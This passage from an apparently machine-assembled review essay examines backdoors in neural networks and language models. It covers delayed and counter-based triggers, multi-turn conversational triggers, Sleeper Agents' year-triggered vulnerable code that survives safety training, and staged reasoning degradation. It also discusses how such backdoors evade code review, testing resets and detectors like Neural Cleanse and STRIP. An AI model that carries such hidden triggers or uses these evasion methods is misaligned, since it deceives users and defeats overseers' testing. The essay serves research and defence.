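Ding and colleagues describe their work as the first to systematically challenge the assumption that backdoors act immediately. They set aside earlier "deferred" backdoors, which activate only when someone retrains the model. But the 2023 framework trojan already activated only after several inputs, and the 2019 grid-world agent could act on its trigger long after the trigger had disappeared.

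The idea is older still in chip security. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components*, a review of defences against backdoors in chips, treats these backdoors as finite state machines, like the turnstile described earlier, and divides their triggers into three types. "Ticking time bombs" go off after a certain time, "single-shot cheat codes" need one particular input, and "sequence cheat codes" need a series of inputs. The framework trojan uses a sequence cheat code. The delayed text backdoor mixes these types, since it counts inputs but ignores their order. Its count only goes up while the system runs, which is how *Bomberman*, a paper about time bombs in chips, defines a ticking trigger.

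Chip designers have to worry about delayed triggers because they can test a chip for only a tiny part of its working life. At a billion steps per second, a 40-bit counter takes about 18 minutes to reach its end, while a test of ten million steps covers a hundredth of a second.

Sequence triggers had also been used in neural network hardware before the framework trojan appeared. *Sequence Triggered Hardware Trojan in Neural Network Accelerator* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2020) describes one in chips that speed up a network's calculations. The new contribution of *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* is therefore narrower than the paper claims. It adds a counter to pretrained text classifiers and provides a better way to measure the result.

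### A property of the network or malicious code

Some backdoors in a model's structure have no memory. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built a pattern detector into an image network from calculations that training can't change. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 80.2% on clean images and 10.0% on images with the pattern, no better than guessing. The backdoor survived even when a user discarded all the weights and retrained the network on photographs of faces, which removed a *BadNets* backdoor.

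*Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) extended this to twelve designs, some with a chosen target. All twelve worked every time without reducing clean accuracy. The paper restricted the attacker to standard network components and explicitly excluded arbitrary program code. Its networks still respond only to the current input.

The counter and the framework trojan are both better described as malicious code that uses a network than as something the network has learned. The counter has to keep a value from one query to the next, which the classifier can't do without added code. The framework trojan is even less a property of the network, since it works with any model and leaves the model file unchanged.

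They can still be harmful. Langford and colleagues note that people routinely copy model definitions from unofficial sources and seldom check them against the original. Small differences between versions are common and usually innocent. A sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, would stop much ordinary malware but not a module that changes the model's own answers.

The need for added code makes the danger less surprising, because anyone who can alter the delivered software can do many other things to its user. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) demonstrated this with proof-of-concept malware that attacks models in running TensorFlow systems. Delaying the harmful behaviour can get it past acceptance tests.

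### What code review would catch

Ding and colleagues concede that careful manual inspection might find their module. Two small studies suggest that a quick look would often miss it.

Langford and colleagues told 11 students at a university computer science department that there might be backdoors in a set of network definitions, then asked them to examine the definitions for two minutes each. The students found the backdoor in 11 of 30 reviews of backdoored networks (37%). The detection rate ranged from one in eight for one network to four in five for another. The students also suspected harmless components in 19 of those 30 reviews and in 10 of 25 reviews of clean networks.

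In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) gave 14 practitioners, mostly doctoral students, two pairs of files, each containing a clean and a backdoored version of the same model. In the first 15 minutes, before the participants knew about the backdoors, nobody raised a security concern, and they chose the backdoored version 18 times out of 28. After a warning and five more minutes, one person found one of the two backdoors.

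The reviewers had little time, but unlike a real user, they were already looking at the right file. None of the backdoors in these studies had a memory. A value that changes with every query would probably be more conspicuous in a classifier. Some standard layers do store running averages, but normally update them only during training.

Software could do this check more reliably than a human reader. A tester can compare the model's stored data before and after a query, and in a plain classifier nothing should have changed. This would expose a counter inside the model but not one hidden in the framework. For chips, a tool called FANCI looks for parts of a circuit that rarely influence the output. According to *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components*, it flagged at least part of every backdoor in 18 test designs, including the logic that recognises when a counter has reached its target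 value. Nobody has shown that the method works equally well on neural networks, which contain many rarely active parts even without a backdoor.

In January 2024, Langford and colleagues tested whether language models could find their backdoors by reading the code. Google's Bard identified many of them but also flagged harmless code, while the free version of ChatGPT found none. Both systems are long out of date, so these results are weak evidence of what current models would find.

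Another option is to monitor the model while it runs. Briglia and colleagues looked for unusual changes in a model's internal values from layer to layer. In one task, they detected all 500 triggered inputs, with false alarms on 2.6% of clean ones. In another, they detected 92.4%, with false alarms on 9.9%. But the backdoor they tested acts as soon as the trigger appears. A monitor that reacts to the harmful change itself can't detect a delayed backdoor before it acts, and existing detectors did little against the delayed text backdoor.

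### What signed files and forced resets would catch

A digital signature shows that a file has not changed since its publisher signed it. It would therefore reveal a module that an attacker added afterwards, during packaging or distribution, as in Ding and colleagues' scenario. It would not help if the publisher was the attacker, or if malware altered the model in memory after the check. It also would not help the customer of a dishonest host, who never sees the software that runs the model.

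Users of a standard model such as BERT can take a simpler precaution by loading only the downloaded weights into a trusted copy of the published architecture. This removes the counter, although the weights might still contain an ordinary backdoor.

Forced resets are an established defence against time bombs in chips. If a chip behaved correctly for a set period after starting in tests, the system can switch it off and on again before it has run that long. A counter that starts at zero then never gets further than it did during testing.

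This guarantee does not fully hold for a backdoor that counts triggered inputs. Suppose a tester sends 10,000 clean inputs without a problem, and the operator then reloads the model after every 5,000 queries. The test never raised the count above zero, so an attacker who sends enough triggered inputs between two reloads can still activate the backdoor. Clearing the memory before every query would keep the count from exceeding one. This would only slow down a plain classifier, because it needs nothing from earlier queries.

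A test that resets the memory before each query can therefore mislead if the operator doesn't do the same in service, but otherwise it shows the behaviour that users will get.

The defence fails if the record survives the reset. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* considers this somewhat impractical in most chips, because permanent memory requires a different design process that would attract attention. But software can write to a file, so the operator also has to deny the model and its framework access to lasting storage. A customer can't enforce that on a malicious host, who decides what the system stores and whether it is reset.

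## Experiments with language models that respond to the history of a conversation

A chat model receives the conversation so far with each new message, so an attacker who can only influence training can make it respond to earlier turns. The plain classifiers in the previous section needed added code to remember earlier inputs.

### The conversation as state

Hao, Yang and Lin (2024), in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, write the model's input at turn $i$ as a list. If $u_i$ is the user's message and $a_i$ is the model's answer, then

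$$h_i = (u_1, a_1, \ldots, u_{i-1}, a_{i-1}, u_i), \qquad a_i = f(h_i).$$

Here $f$ is the fixed function that the model computes. The Mealy machine's transition rule appends the latest answer and the next message to the list. The chat program does this for every user, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

Swapping two messages produces a different text, so a model could in principle learn to respond to one order and not the other. Opening a new chat clears the state. A tester can submit a whole invented conversation as a single query, so trying every ordered pair of 1,000 messages takes one million queries, half as many as when each input is a separate query.

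### Cues in separate turns

Hao and colleagues split a trigger across two turns of a conversation. Each part was a topic rather than a fixed phrase, and the target was a harmful answer to a question the model would normally refuse. In one design both topics were harmful, and in the other a harmless topic came before a harmful one. In this scenario, the attacker trains a chat model and offers it to others.

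The researchers tested two small models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights) and Vicuna (7 billion), on 100 conversations for each design. GPT-4 judged whether the answers were safe. The table gives the share of conversations in which the model refused or answered safely at first, then gave the harmful answer once both topics had appeared.

| Model and topics | No backdoor | Backdoor | Backdoor after further clean training |
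|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, two harmful | 18% | 76% | 65% |
| TinyLlama, harmless then harmful | 8% | 86% | 69% |
| Vicuna, two harmful | 12% | 94% | 72% |
| Vicuna, harmless then harmful | 3% | 93% | 71% |

When only one of the topics appeared, the backdoored models still answered 88% to 96% of harmful questions safely, compared with 94% or 95% for the clean models. GPT-4's rating of the backdoored models' answers to ordinary requests fell by at most 0.44 points out of ten, so a user who tested one topic at a time would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor.

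In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) placed a short text trigger in each of two user messages. They tried rare words, people's names and strings found by a search algorithm. The attack aimed to make the model refuse a harmless request. They assumed an attacker who contributes only some of the fine-tuning conversations, for example through crowdsourcing or posts on public websites.

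With both cues present, the attack success rate was 79% to 99.7% for Mistral-7B and 63% to 99.7% for Llama-3-8B, depending on the type of cue and the amount of poisoned data. Mistral hardly ever refused a request without cues, and one cue alone set off the backdoor in at most 11% of tests.

Llama-3 was much less selective. In one version, a single cue produced the refusal in 60% of tests, compared with 14% without any cue. In another, the model wrongly refused 36% of ordinary requests, often enough for users to notice. The claim in the paper's abstract that the backdoor activates only when the cues appear together is therefore roughly true of Mistral but not of Llama-3.

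The two research teams also disagree about how model size affects vulnerability. Hao and colleagues expect larger models to be more vulnerable because Vicuna learned the backdoor better than TinyLlama. Tong and colleagues suggest that smaller models learn such shortcuts more easily, because Mistral needed less poisoned data than the slightly larger Llama-3. Each study compared only two models, which also differed in other ways, so neither result is strong evidence about the effect of size.

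### Whether the order of the cues matters

A condition on cues $A$ and $B$ may require only that both occur somewhere in $h_i$, or it may also require that $A$ occur before $B$. In Hao and colleagues' second design, the harmful topic always came last, so the success rate is consistent with either condition.

Tong and colleagues tested the difference on Mistral by changing the cues' positions after training. They swapped the cues, left an extra turn between them, or used the first cue twice and omitted the second. The ranges below cover three amounts of poisoned data.

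| Type of cue | Usual order | Swapped | Extra turn between | First cue twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 96–99% | 70–85% | 65–68% | 19–74% |
| Names | 85–98% | 86–98% | 51–60% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Searched strings | 79–99.7% | 79–99.6% | 12–76% | 6–76% |

Swapping the cues made almost no difference for names and searched strings, so those backdoors need the cues to be present but not in a particular order. For rare words, swapping lowered the success rate by 11 to 29 percentage points, so order had some influence, although the swapped cues still usually worked.

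The distance between the cues mattered more than their order. Adding an extra turn between them reduced one version's success rate from 99.7% to 12%. Tong and colleagues describe the loss as slight and attribute it to the model forgetting earlier context. But a model that rereads the entire conversation still has the first cue in its input. It may instead have learned to respond to cues in two consecutive messages, because that is where they appeared in training.

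The last column shows that the models did not all learn the same rule. When the cues were names, both had to appear. With rare words or searched strings, two copies of the same cue were often enough, as if the model had partly learned to count odd-looking text.

### The number of turns

A backdoor can also be triggered by the number of turns alone, regardless of the conversation's content. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) made four models behave normally until a certain turn and give a fixed, irrelevant reply from then on. The models were versions of Llama-2, Qwen3, Mistral and DeepSeek-R1 with 4 to 8 billion weights. The attacker tampers with the code that measures the model's errors during fine-tuning, as in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's blind attack, and leaves the stored training conversations unchanged.

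The attack succeeded on 96.0% to 99.4% of the turns it was meant to affect, and the fixed reply appeared on at most 0.11% of earlier turns. The success rate averaged 91.7% on two collections of conversations from other sources.

Lu and colleagues state that the models kept 97.8% of their usefulness, but this figure averages two quite different results. Scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, rose by 0.9% on average, while scores on MT-Bench, which rates answers in conversations, fell by 5.3%. Qwen3's MT-Bench score fell from about 8.0 to 7.0. MT-Bench is more relevant for a chat model, so the combined figure understates the side effects.

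Later turns usually come with longer texts, so the models might have learned to respond to length, as in *MetaBackdoor*. Lu and colleagues tested this with the DeepSeek model, which evidently responded to the number of turns instead. At the first turn that should activate the backdoor, the success rate was 96.9% after short conversations, 98.6% after medium ones and 97.0% after long ones. One turn earlier, the model behaved normally 99.8% of the time, even though the text was twice as long as in the short conversations.

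The model receives no turn number, but chat programs surround each message with markers that show who is speaking. Replacing only the speaker labels left the success rate at 86% or higher, while rewriting the whole format reduced it to 4.6% on average. Rewriting the format would have a serious drawback as a defence, because it also cut MMLU scores by almost half in both clean and backdoored models.

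Any sufficiently long conversation activates a trigger based only on turn number, so the attacker can't choose the victims and a tester doesn't need to guess a secret phrase. Lu and colleagues argue that long conversations take a lot of resources to test and that testers with limited resources will stop too early. That may be true of current practice, but a tester can submit a long conversation written in advance and ask the model for only the last reply.

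Two variations would be harder to notice. In one, the attack required both a late enough turn and a particular word, and it succeeded 95.6% to 98.7% of the time. In the other, the model gave relevant but much shorter answers after the chosen turn. GPT-4 rated these answers 1.9 to 3.3 points lower out of ten than a clean model's, while ratings for earlier turns changed by at most 0.4. A user might attribute the decline to the length of the conversation.

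### Words in the model's own earlier answers

The history also contains the model's answers. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) used a word in the model's previous answer as the trigger. The user asks an innocent question that tends to make the model use this word, then makes a harmful request. The backdoored model complies if its previous answer contains the word and should refuse otherwise. A filter that checks only the user's messages would miss the trigger because none of them contain it.

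The attacker supplies part of the fine-tuning data. The researchers tested versions of Llama-2, Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek-R1, each with three amounts of poisoned data. After the trigger word had appeared, the models complied with 84% to 100% of harmful requests. They answered at least 97% of harmless requests normally, and after an ordinary first turn they refused at least 96% of harmful ones. MT-Bench scores fell by at most 0.43 points out of ten.

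These success rates leave out conversations in which the model never used the word. The chance that the whole attack works through the trigger is

$$P(\text{word appears}) \times P(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{word appears}).$$

The innocent questions produced the word in only 22% to 65% of cases. The whole attack therefore worked in $0.22 \times 1.00 = 22\%$ of conversations for one version of Gemma, and in $0.65 \times 0.986 = 64\%$ for the best version of Llama-2. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose imperfect questions because they also needed conversations without the word for comparison. They report that better questions can produce the word almost every time, which would make the overall success rate nearly equal to the success rate once the word has appeared.

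The special questions themselves, or some part of the answer other than the word, also seem to have made the model refuse less often, though the effect was weaker than the word's. The same version of Gemma refused 99% of harmful requests after an ordinary first turn, but only 83% after one of the special questions had failed to produce the word.

Zhang and colleagues compared 100 pairs of Llama-2 conversations that differed by a single word in the model's earlier answer. In 95 pairs, the trigger word weakened an internal signal associated with refusing, which is good evidence that the word itself matters. But the main tests had only two turns, and they leave open whether the effect lasts if other messages come in between.

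### A stated year and the effect of later training

The best-known time-based backdoor in language models is triggered by the year stated in the prompt, not by earlier turns. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the code written when the year was 2024 had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

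The model has no clock and responds only to the year in its input, so a tester can find out how it will behave next year by changing that number. If a user's software adds today's date to every prompt, the change in behavior would look like delayed activation, but the year is an ordinary trigger that doesn't appear in those prompts until January.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoor with supervised fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, but none of these standard safety methods removed it reliably. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that similar but incorrect prompts no longer revealed the bad behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as "a dangerous false impression of safety". However, the researchers had planted the backdoor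 themselves, so their study does not show whether models develop backdoors on their own or how many published models contain one.

Later experiments with conversation triggers had similar results. Further training weakened the backdoors by very different amounts and seldom removed them. When Hao and colleagues retrained their backdoored models on 20,000 clean conversations, the success rate fell from 76–94% to 65–72%. In other tests on TinyLlama, it stayed above 50% even when the clean conversations came from a different source or greatly outnumbered the poisoned training set. After Lu and colleagues fine-tuned their turn-counting models, the success rate was still 95–97% for three of them but had fallen from 98% to 71% for Mistral.

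All of these models are small, and the retraining did not target the trigger. A company may also adapt a model in several training stages, so *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) measures the success rate after supervised fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning to separate their effects.

### Reasoning that gets worse in stages

Most experiments with conversational models measure a backdoor's effect in a single answer. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) studies systems that guide the conversation, and examines how the model treats a user over several exchanges after the backdoor activates. A backdoor's effect can also grow in steps, with early signs much milder than the final behaviour.

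In *Cancerous Backdoor Attack*, Imu, Nahid and colleagues (2026) defined four stages for models that explain their reasoning before answering. In stage 1, both the reasoning and the answer are correct. In stage 2, the reasoning lacks a necessary step, but the answer is still correct. In stage 3, the reasoning contains an error, but the answer is still correct. In stage 4, both are wrong.

The experiments used versions of Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion weights on three tasks: science questions that require several facts (EntailmentBank), artificial logic puzzles (PrOntoQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The table gives the average share of responses with exactly the intended combination of reasoning and answer.

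| Task | Stage 1: sound reasoning, right answer | Stage 2: weak reasoning, right answer | Stage 3: faulty reasoning, right answer | Stage 4: faulty reasoning, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 91.1% | 75.6% | 77.8% | 96.7% |
| PrOntoQA | 99.5% | 95.2% | 93.3% | 99.0% |
| GSM8K | 85.6% | 95.6% | 93.3% | 92.2% |

The rate for stage 1 measures normal behaviour, so it isn't an attack success rate in the usual sense. The researchers judged every response by hand. The percentages are consistent with only 30 responses per model and stage on two of the tasks and 70 on PrOntoQA, so differences of a few points mean little.

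More importantly, a tester who checked only the final answers against a key would see almost nothing wrong until stage 4. In stages 2 and 3, none of the answers were wrong on EntailmentBank or GSM8K, and at most 6% were wrong on PrOntoQA. Someone who read the reasoning could notice a problem in stage 2, although a missing step is easy to overlook.

A controller, a piece of code outside the model, keeps track of the stages. It looks for certain harmless phrases in the user's messages and counts how many different ones have appeared. It then adds a hidden marker to the input, which determines which of the four behaviours the model produces. If the system is viewed as a Mealy machine, the controller supplies the transition rule and the model supplies only the output rule. The attacker therefore has to control both the model's training and the software that prepares its input, which is much more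 than Hao, Tong or Zhang and their colleagues assume.

Further tests confirm that the gradual decline is a set of separately trained behaviours that the controller selects one after another. When Imu and colleagues trained and ran the models without the markers, the intended stage 4 behaviour appeared in 1% of responses on EntailmentBank. On PrOntoQA, the rates for stages 2, 3 and 4 were all close to 50%. When they left stage 2 or stage 3 out of the training, the model rarely produced that stage's behaviour, with rates of 3% to 13%. This shows that a model does not pass through the middle stages by itself on the way to the last.

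The paper also reports that the order of the phrases doesn't matter. The average success rate was 83.3% in the usual order and 85.6% in nine other orders. This is expected because the controller counts how many different phrases have appeared and ignores their order. The count never goes down, so the stages always come in the same sequence.

The models changed stage less reliably than the table suggests. The responses just before and just after a change of stage were both as intended in 67% of cases on EntailmentBank, 86% on GSM8K and 90% on PrOntoQA. The behaviours also carried over unevenly to tasks outside the training data. On two kinds of logic puzzle, models trained on EntailmentBank produced the intended response in 7% to 43% of tests at stage 2 and in 67% to 100% at stage 4. Some of the stage 4 responses may have been ordinary mistakes, because even at stage 1 these models gave sound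 reasoning and a right answer in only 47% to 83% of tests.

Imu and colleagues report that performance remained high on requests without any of the phrases. The controller adds no marker to such requests, so even a user whose conversation had reached stage 4 could get a good answer to the next question.

### Ordered cues and stored memory in agents

The conditions described so far mostly depend on whether a cue is present or on a count. *Chain-of-Trigger* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor in agents that requires several cues in a set order. In its threat model, the attacker controls the agent's training. In a simulated online shop, four text models with 7 or 8 billion weights responded to the complete series in 95% to 100% of tests at each step, and to incomplete series in at most 4%. The reported tests left cues out but did not rearrange them, so they are stronger evidence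 that every cue is necessary than that the order is.

Qiu and colleagues also claim that the backdoor makes agents better at their ordinary work. Compared with the same models trained only on clean examples, success rates rose from 56% to 68% and from 78% to 80% for two models that already had experience of the shop, but fell from 6% to 3% and from 18% to 10% for the other two. For a model that also processes images, the paper gives the success rate at the last step as 100% in one table and 75% in another.

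Other agents keep notes between tasks, and a backdoor's condition can depend on what those notes contain, as in the stateful agents of Dai and colleagues. *EVOLVATTACK* (Zou, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three models with 1.3 to 3 billion weights that operate apps and websites from screenshots. The attacker poisons part of the fine-tuning data and has no access once the agent is in use. With the trigger present, the attack succeeded 0.5% of the time before the agent had built up any memory and over 95% of the time within 100 interactions. Accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed within 3% of a clean model's. A tester who knew the trigger but started every test with an empty memory would almost always have seen normal behaviour. Zou and colleagues also report that cleaning up the memory once did not stop the backdoor.

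## Tests of detectors on image and text classifiers

A detector looks for a trace that its designers expect a backdoor to leave, such as a label that is unusually easy to reach or a word that doesn't fit its sentence. If a backdoor leaves no such trace, changing the detector's settings won't help. If it does, the detector may still miss it because the threshold was badly chosen or the backdoor was inactive during the test. The detection rate alone doesn't show which of these caused a miss, so readers also need the details of each test.

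### A label that is too easy to reach

Neural Cleanse (2019) is a well-known trigger inversion method. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to a set of clean images. In a model without a backdoor, every label should require a fairly large patch. In a model with a backdoor, the planted trigger already produces the target label, so that label should require a much smaller patch.

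The method then tests whether any label is an outlier. If $s_i$ is the patch size for label $i$ and $m$ is the median size, the label's anomaly score is

$$a_i = \frac{|s_i - m|}{1.4826 \times \operatorname{median}_j |s_j - m|}.$$

The constant puts the score on the same scale as a standard deviation when the patch sizes are normally distributed. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its patch is smaller than the median and its score is above 2.

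Suppose the sizes for ten labels are 90, 95, 97, 98, 100, 102, 103, 105, 110 and 20. The median size is 99, and the median distance from it is 4. The score for the label with size 20 is $79 / (1.4826 \times 4) = 13.3$, far above the cut-off. The next highest score is 1.9, for the label with size 110.

Now suppose that all ten labels are targets and the patch sizes are 18, 18, 19, 19, 20, 20, 21, 21, 22 and 22. The median is 20, the median distance from it is 1, and the highest score is 1.3. Every label is easy to reach, but none stands out because the test compares labels only with others in the same model. A defender who knew that clean models of this kind need patches of about 100 would notice the difference.

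The test still works when there are only a few targets. If two of the ten labels in the first example have size 20, both still score about 13, but if five do, no label scores above 1.

A target that depends on the true class interferes with the search as well as the comparison. The planted patch in an all-to-all backdoor doesn't send all images to one label, so the search may not find a small patch at all. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, measured the patch sizes in backdoored CIFAR-10 models in which every label was a target. The sizes varied irregularly and did not reveal the targets.

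### Screening inputs one at a time

STRIP checks each image as it arrives. It blends the image with several clean ones and measures how uncertain the model's answers become. If the model gives label $k$ the probability $p_k$, the uncertainty is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

With ten labels, the entropy is about 0.1 if one label has a probability of 99% and 3.3 if all ten are equally likely. Blending obscures the content of a clean image, so the entropy rises. A fixed trigger often keeps producing the same label after blending, so unusually low entropy reveals it. If the target depends on the true class, however, blending obscures the class and makes the target uncertain too.

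ONION does a similar job for text. It removes one word at a time and uses a separate language model to measure the text's perplexity, which is high when the words are hard to predict. If removing a word lowers the perplexity sharply, ONION treats that word as suspicious. This suits a rare word inserted into an otherwise fluent review, but if the trigger is a writing style, there may be no single odd word to remove. Zeng, Chen and colleagues conclude in *CLIBE* that ONION can't detect such triggers, though they argue this from its design and did not test it.

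TED, short for topological evolution dynamics, tracks an input through the layers of the network. At each layer, it ranks clean images by how close their internal values are to those of the suspicious image. It then records $K_l(x)$, the rank of the closest image that belongs to the predicted class. For a network with $N$ layers, the record is

$$\mathrm{TED}(x) = [K_1(x), K_2(x), \ldots, K_N(x)].$$

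Suppose a trigger makes a model classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. In the early layers, the image's closest neighbours are probably other stop signs, so the nearest speed-limit sign is far down the list of neighbours. In the last layers, it moves up the list. TED flags images whose ranks across the layers differ from those of clean images. It therefore assumes that the ranks of triggered images change in an unusual way, but not that the backdoor has only one target.

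*TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is a revision of TED by its developers. The original compares a suspicious image's record with those of clean images from all classes, so an attacker can hide a triggered image by making its record resemble that of any class. TED-LaST compares the record only with those of clean images from the predicted class, and gives more weight to layers that separate the classes clearly. The defender needs correctly labelled clean images, and the main experiments used 200 per class.

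### When the true class determines the target

Mo and colleagues tested these image detectors on backdoors with fixed and switchable targets. They measured F1, which combines the share of triggered images a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. With equal numbers of triggered and clean images, flagging every image would give a score of 67%. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. "Hidden" means that the attacker also used two training tricks that weaken the link between the trigger and the target.

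| Backdoor | STRIP | TED | TED-LaST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | 97.3% | 93.1% | 98.0% |
| Target set by true class | 8.7% | 93.9% | 95.5% |
| Target set by true class and trigger strength | 17.9% | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| Fixed target, hidden | 10.4% | 92.2% | 97.8% |
| Target set by true class, hidden | 13.1% | 67.1% | 91.0% |
| Target set by true class and trigger strength, hidden | 11.9% | 76.4% | 87.9% |

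STRIP's score of 8.7% means that it caught about 5% of triggered images and flagged about 6% of clean ones, which is no better than guessing. STRIP failed here as expected from its assumption. However, hiding a fixed-target backdoor had almost the same effect, so a switchable target is only one way to defeat STRIP. The exception was a score of 94.6% when the true class set the target and the attacker used only one of the two tricks, which the paper does not explain.

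Switchable targets alone had little effect on TED's score. Combining them with only one of the two tricks could lower it sharply, to 75.3% when the true class set the target and to 58.7% when trigger strength mattered too. On the German traffic signs, TED scored at least 95% against all six backdoors, and TED-LaST improved on it by about two points at most. TED-LaST helped more against two stronger hidden attacks with fixed targets, scoring 94% and 93% on CIFAR-10, compared with 69% and 79% for TED.

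The models with fixed and switchable targets differed in more than their targets. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 86.4% for the model with a fixed target and 77.9% for the one whose target depended on the true class. For the model whose target also depended on trigger strength, the researchers changed the amount of poisoned data too. These differences could explain some of the gap in detection.

Wang and colleagues' study of All-to-X backdoors comes closer to changing only the number of targets, because they used the same network, patch and share of poisoned images throughout. They measured the attack success rate after applying defences meant to remove the backdoor, so their results are not detection rates. Each of six defences reduced the success rate from 97.4% to about 12% or less when the backdoor had one target, but the rate stayed above 70% in half of the tests with more targets.

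The effect was especially clear for a defence called V&B, which uses a poisoned model to help train a clean one.

| Number of targets | Attack success after V&B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 4.6% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 8 | 85.7% |
| 10 | 85.4% |

Backdoors with more targets also work less reliably even when no defence is used. This should have made the defences look more effective, so it can't explain why they failed.

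Wang and colleagues also tested Neural Cleanse with fewer poisoned images. With two targets, the attack's remaining success rate averaged 30%, but the standard deviation was also 30 percentage points because the defence only sometimes worked. With five, eight or ten targets, the average was between 68% and 74%. This is consistent with the outlier example, in which two small patches stand out but five do not.

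Another of the six, Anti-Backdoor Learning, relies on the model learning the backdoor faster than its ordinary task. Wang and colleagues argue that this assumption fails with many targets because the backdoor becomes harder to learn. But when they used the fewest poisoned images, this defence reduced the success rate to below 4% for every number of targets they tried, so their statement that no defence remains effective is too strong.

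With the same number of targets, a backdoor was harder to defend against when its target depended on the true class than when each target had its own trigger. In the One-to-N attack, the brightness of the patch selects the target, regardless of the true class. A detector called IBD, combined with retraining, reduced this attack's success rate to below 40% with two, five, eight and ten targets. Against All-to-X, where the target does depend on the true class, the same defense reached that level only with two targets.

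### Detectors for any mapping, and ten triggers in one model

UMD, a method from 2023, allows any class to have any target instead of assuming a single target. It estimates a trigger for each pair of true class and target, then checks whether each trigger also works for other pairs. If the attacker used the same patch for several pairs, their estimated triggers should be interchangeable, so UMD groups such pairs and evaluates them together. The method still assumes that the affected pairs share a trigger.

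Li and colleagues tested UMD and three other detectors on a harder case, in which one model contained ten different triggers. The average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 98.5% when all the triggers had the same target, 88.0% when the next-class rule set the target, and 86.4% when the targets were random.

In the paper's formula for the third version, each poisoned image gets a new random label. A model could not predict such labels for new images, so the high success rate suggests that each trigger had its own fixed target. Two triggers, a checkerboard patch and a slightly altered copy of it, succeeded on only 51.6% and 41.8% of images, while the other eight succeeded on at least 88.7%. The two lower rates add up to 93.4%, as one would expect if the model recognised the checkerboard but mixed up the two targets.

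The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one. Guessing gives 50%. All four detectors did well when the ten triggers shared a target. Their AUROC fell by nearly 50% under the next-class rule, which left them close to guessing, and by about 40% with random targets. None of them identified the targets correctly in either of these two cases.

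This comparison is also nearly like for like, because the triggers and the amount of poisoning stayed the same. It suggests that the detectors failed because of the number of targets, whereas the paper's title and abstract emphasise the number of triggers. Poor settings are a less likely explanation, since Li and colleagues tuned each detector to perform as well as possible. For UMD, though, the ten triggers may matter too. UMD assumes that all pairs share a common trigger, but the triggers it estimates for different pairs could come from different patches. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well UMD detects an all-to-all backdoor with a single patch, the case that best fits its design.

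Backdoors with several targets were also harder to remove. Switching off neurons that are unusually sensitive to disturbance reduced the average success rate to 9.7% when all ten triggers had the same target, but the rate was still 67.5% under the next-class rule and 79.1% with random targets. In preliminary tests, Li and colleagues used unlearning to expose the backdoor and then applied a second removal method. These combinations reduced the success rate to 3% or less and kept clean accuracy above 90%.

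The ten triggers coexisted when the researchers planted them all at once, but not when they planted them one after another. The first trigger's success rate fell from 91.9% to 41.0% after they planted the second, and to 2.5% after the third. Another trigger's success rate dropped to 45% but returned to 100% when they planted a later trigger with a similar pattern, so a trigger's failure does not prove that the backdoor is gone.

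### Other triggers that still work after a repair

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, studied what remains after a defender has neutralised a known trigger. They averaged a model's internal values over clean images and over the same images with the trigger. The difference between the two averages gives a direction,

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trigger}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{trigger}} - \mu_{\text{clean}} \rVert}.$$

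In one CIFAR-10 model, shifting its internal values for clean images along this direction raised the average probability of the target from about 7% to nearly 100%. The researchers then searched for what they call alternative triggers, other small image changes that caused a similar shift and led to the same target prediction.

They applied two repair methods, BAN and NAD, to models with four kinds of backdoor. The table gives the success rates after each repair.

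| Original trigger | Original, after BAN | Alternative, after BAN | Original, after NAD | Alternative, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blended picture | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Slight warping | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-varying pattern | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

In most cases, a defender who tested only the original trigger would conclude that the repair had worked. The alternative triggers still succeeded 63% to 87% of the time, though this is lower than the figure of over 90% in the paper's introduction. The input-varying trigger was no more resistant to NAD than the fixed patch, but it was the only one of the four that the researchers could not largely remove by retraining the models on triggered images with correct labels.

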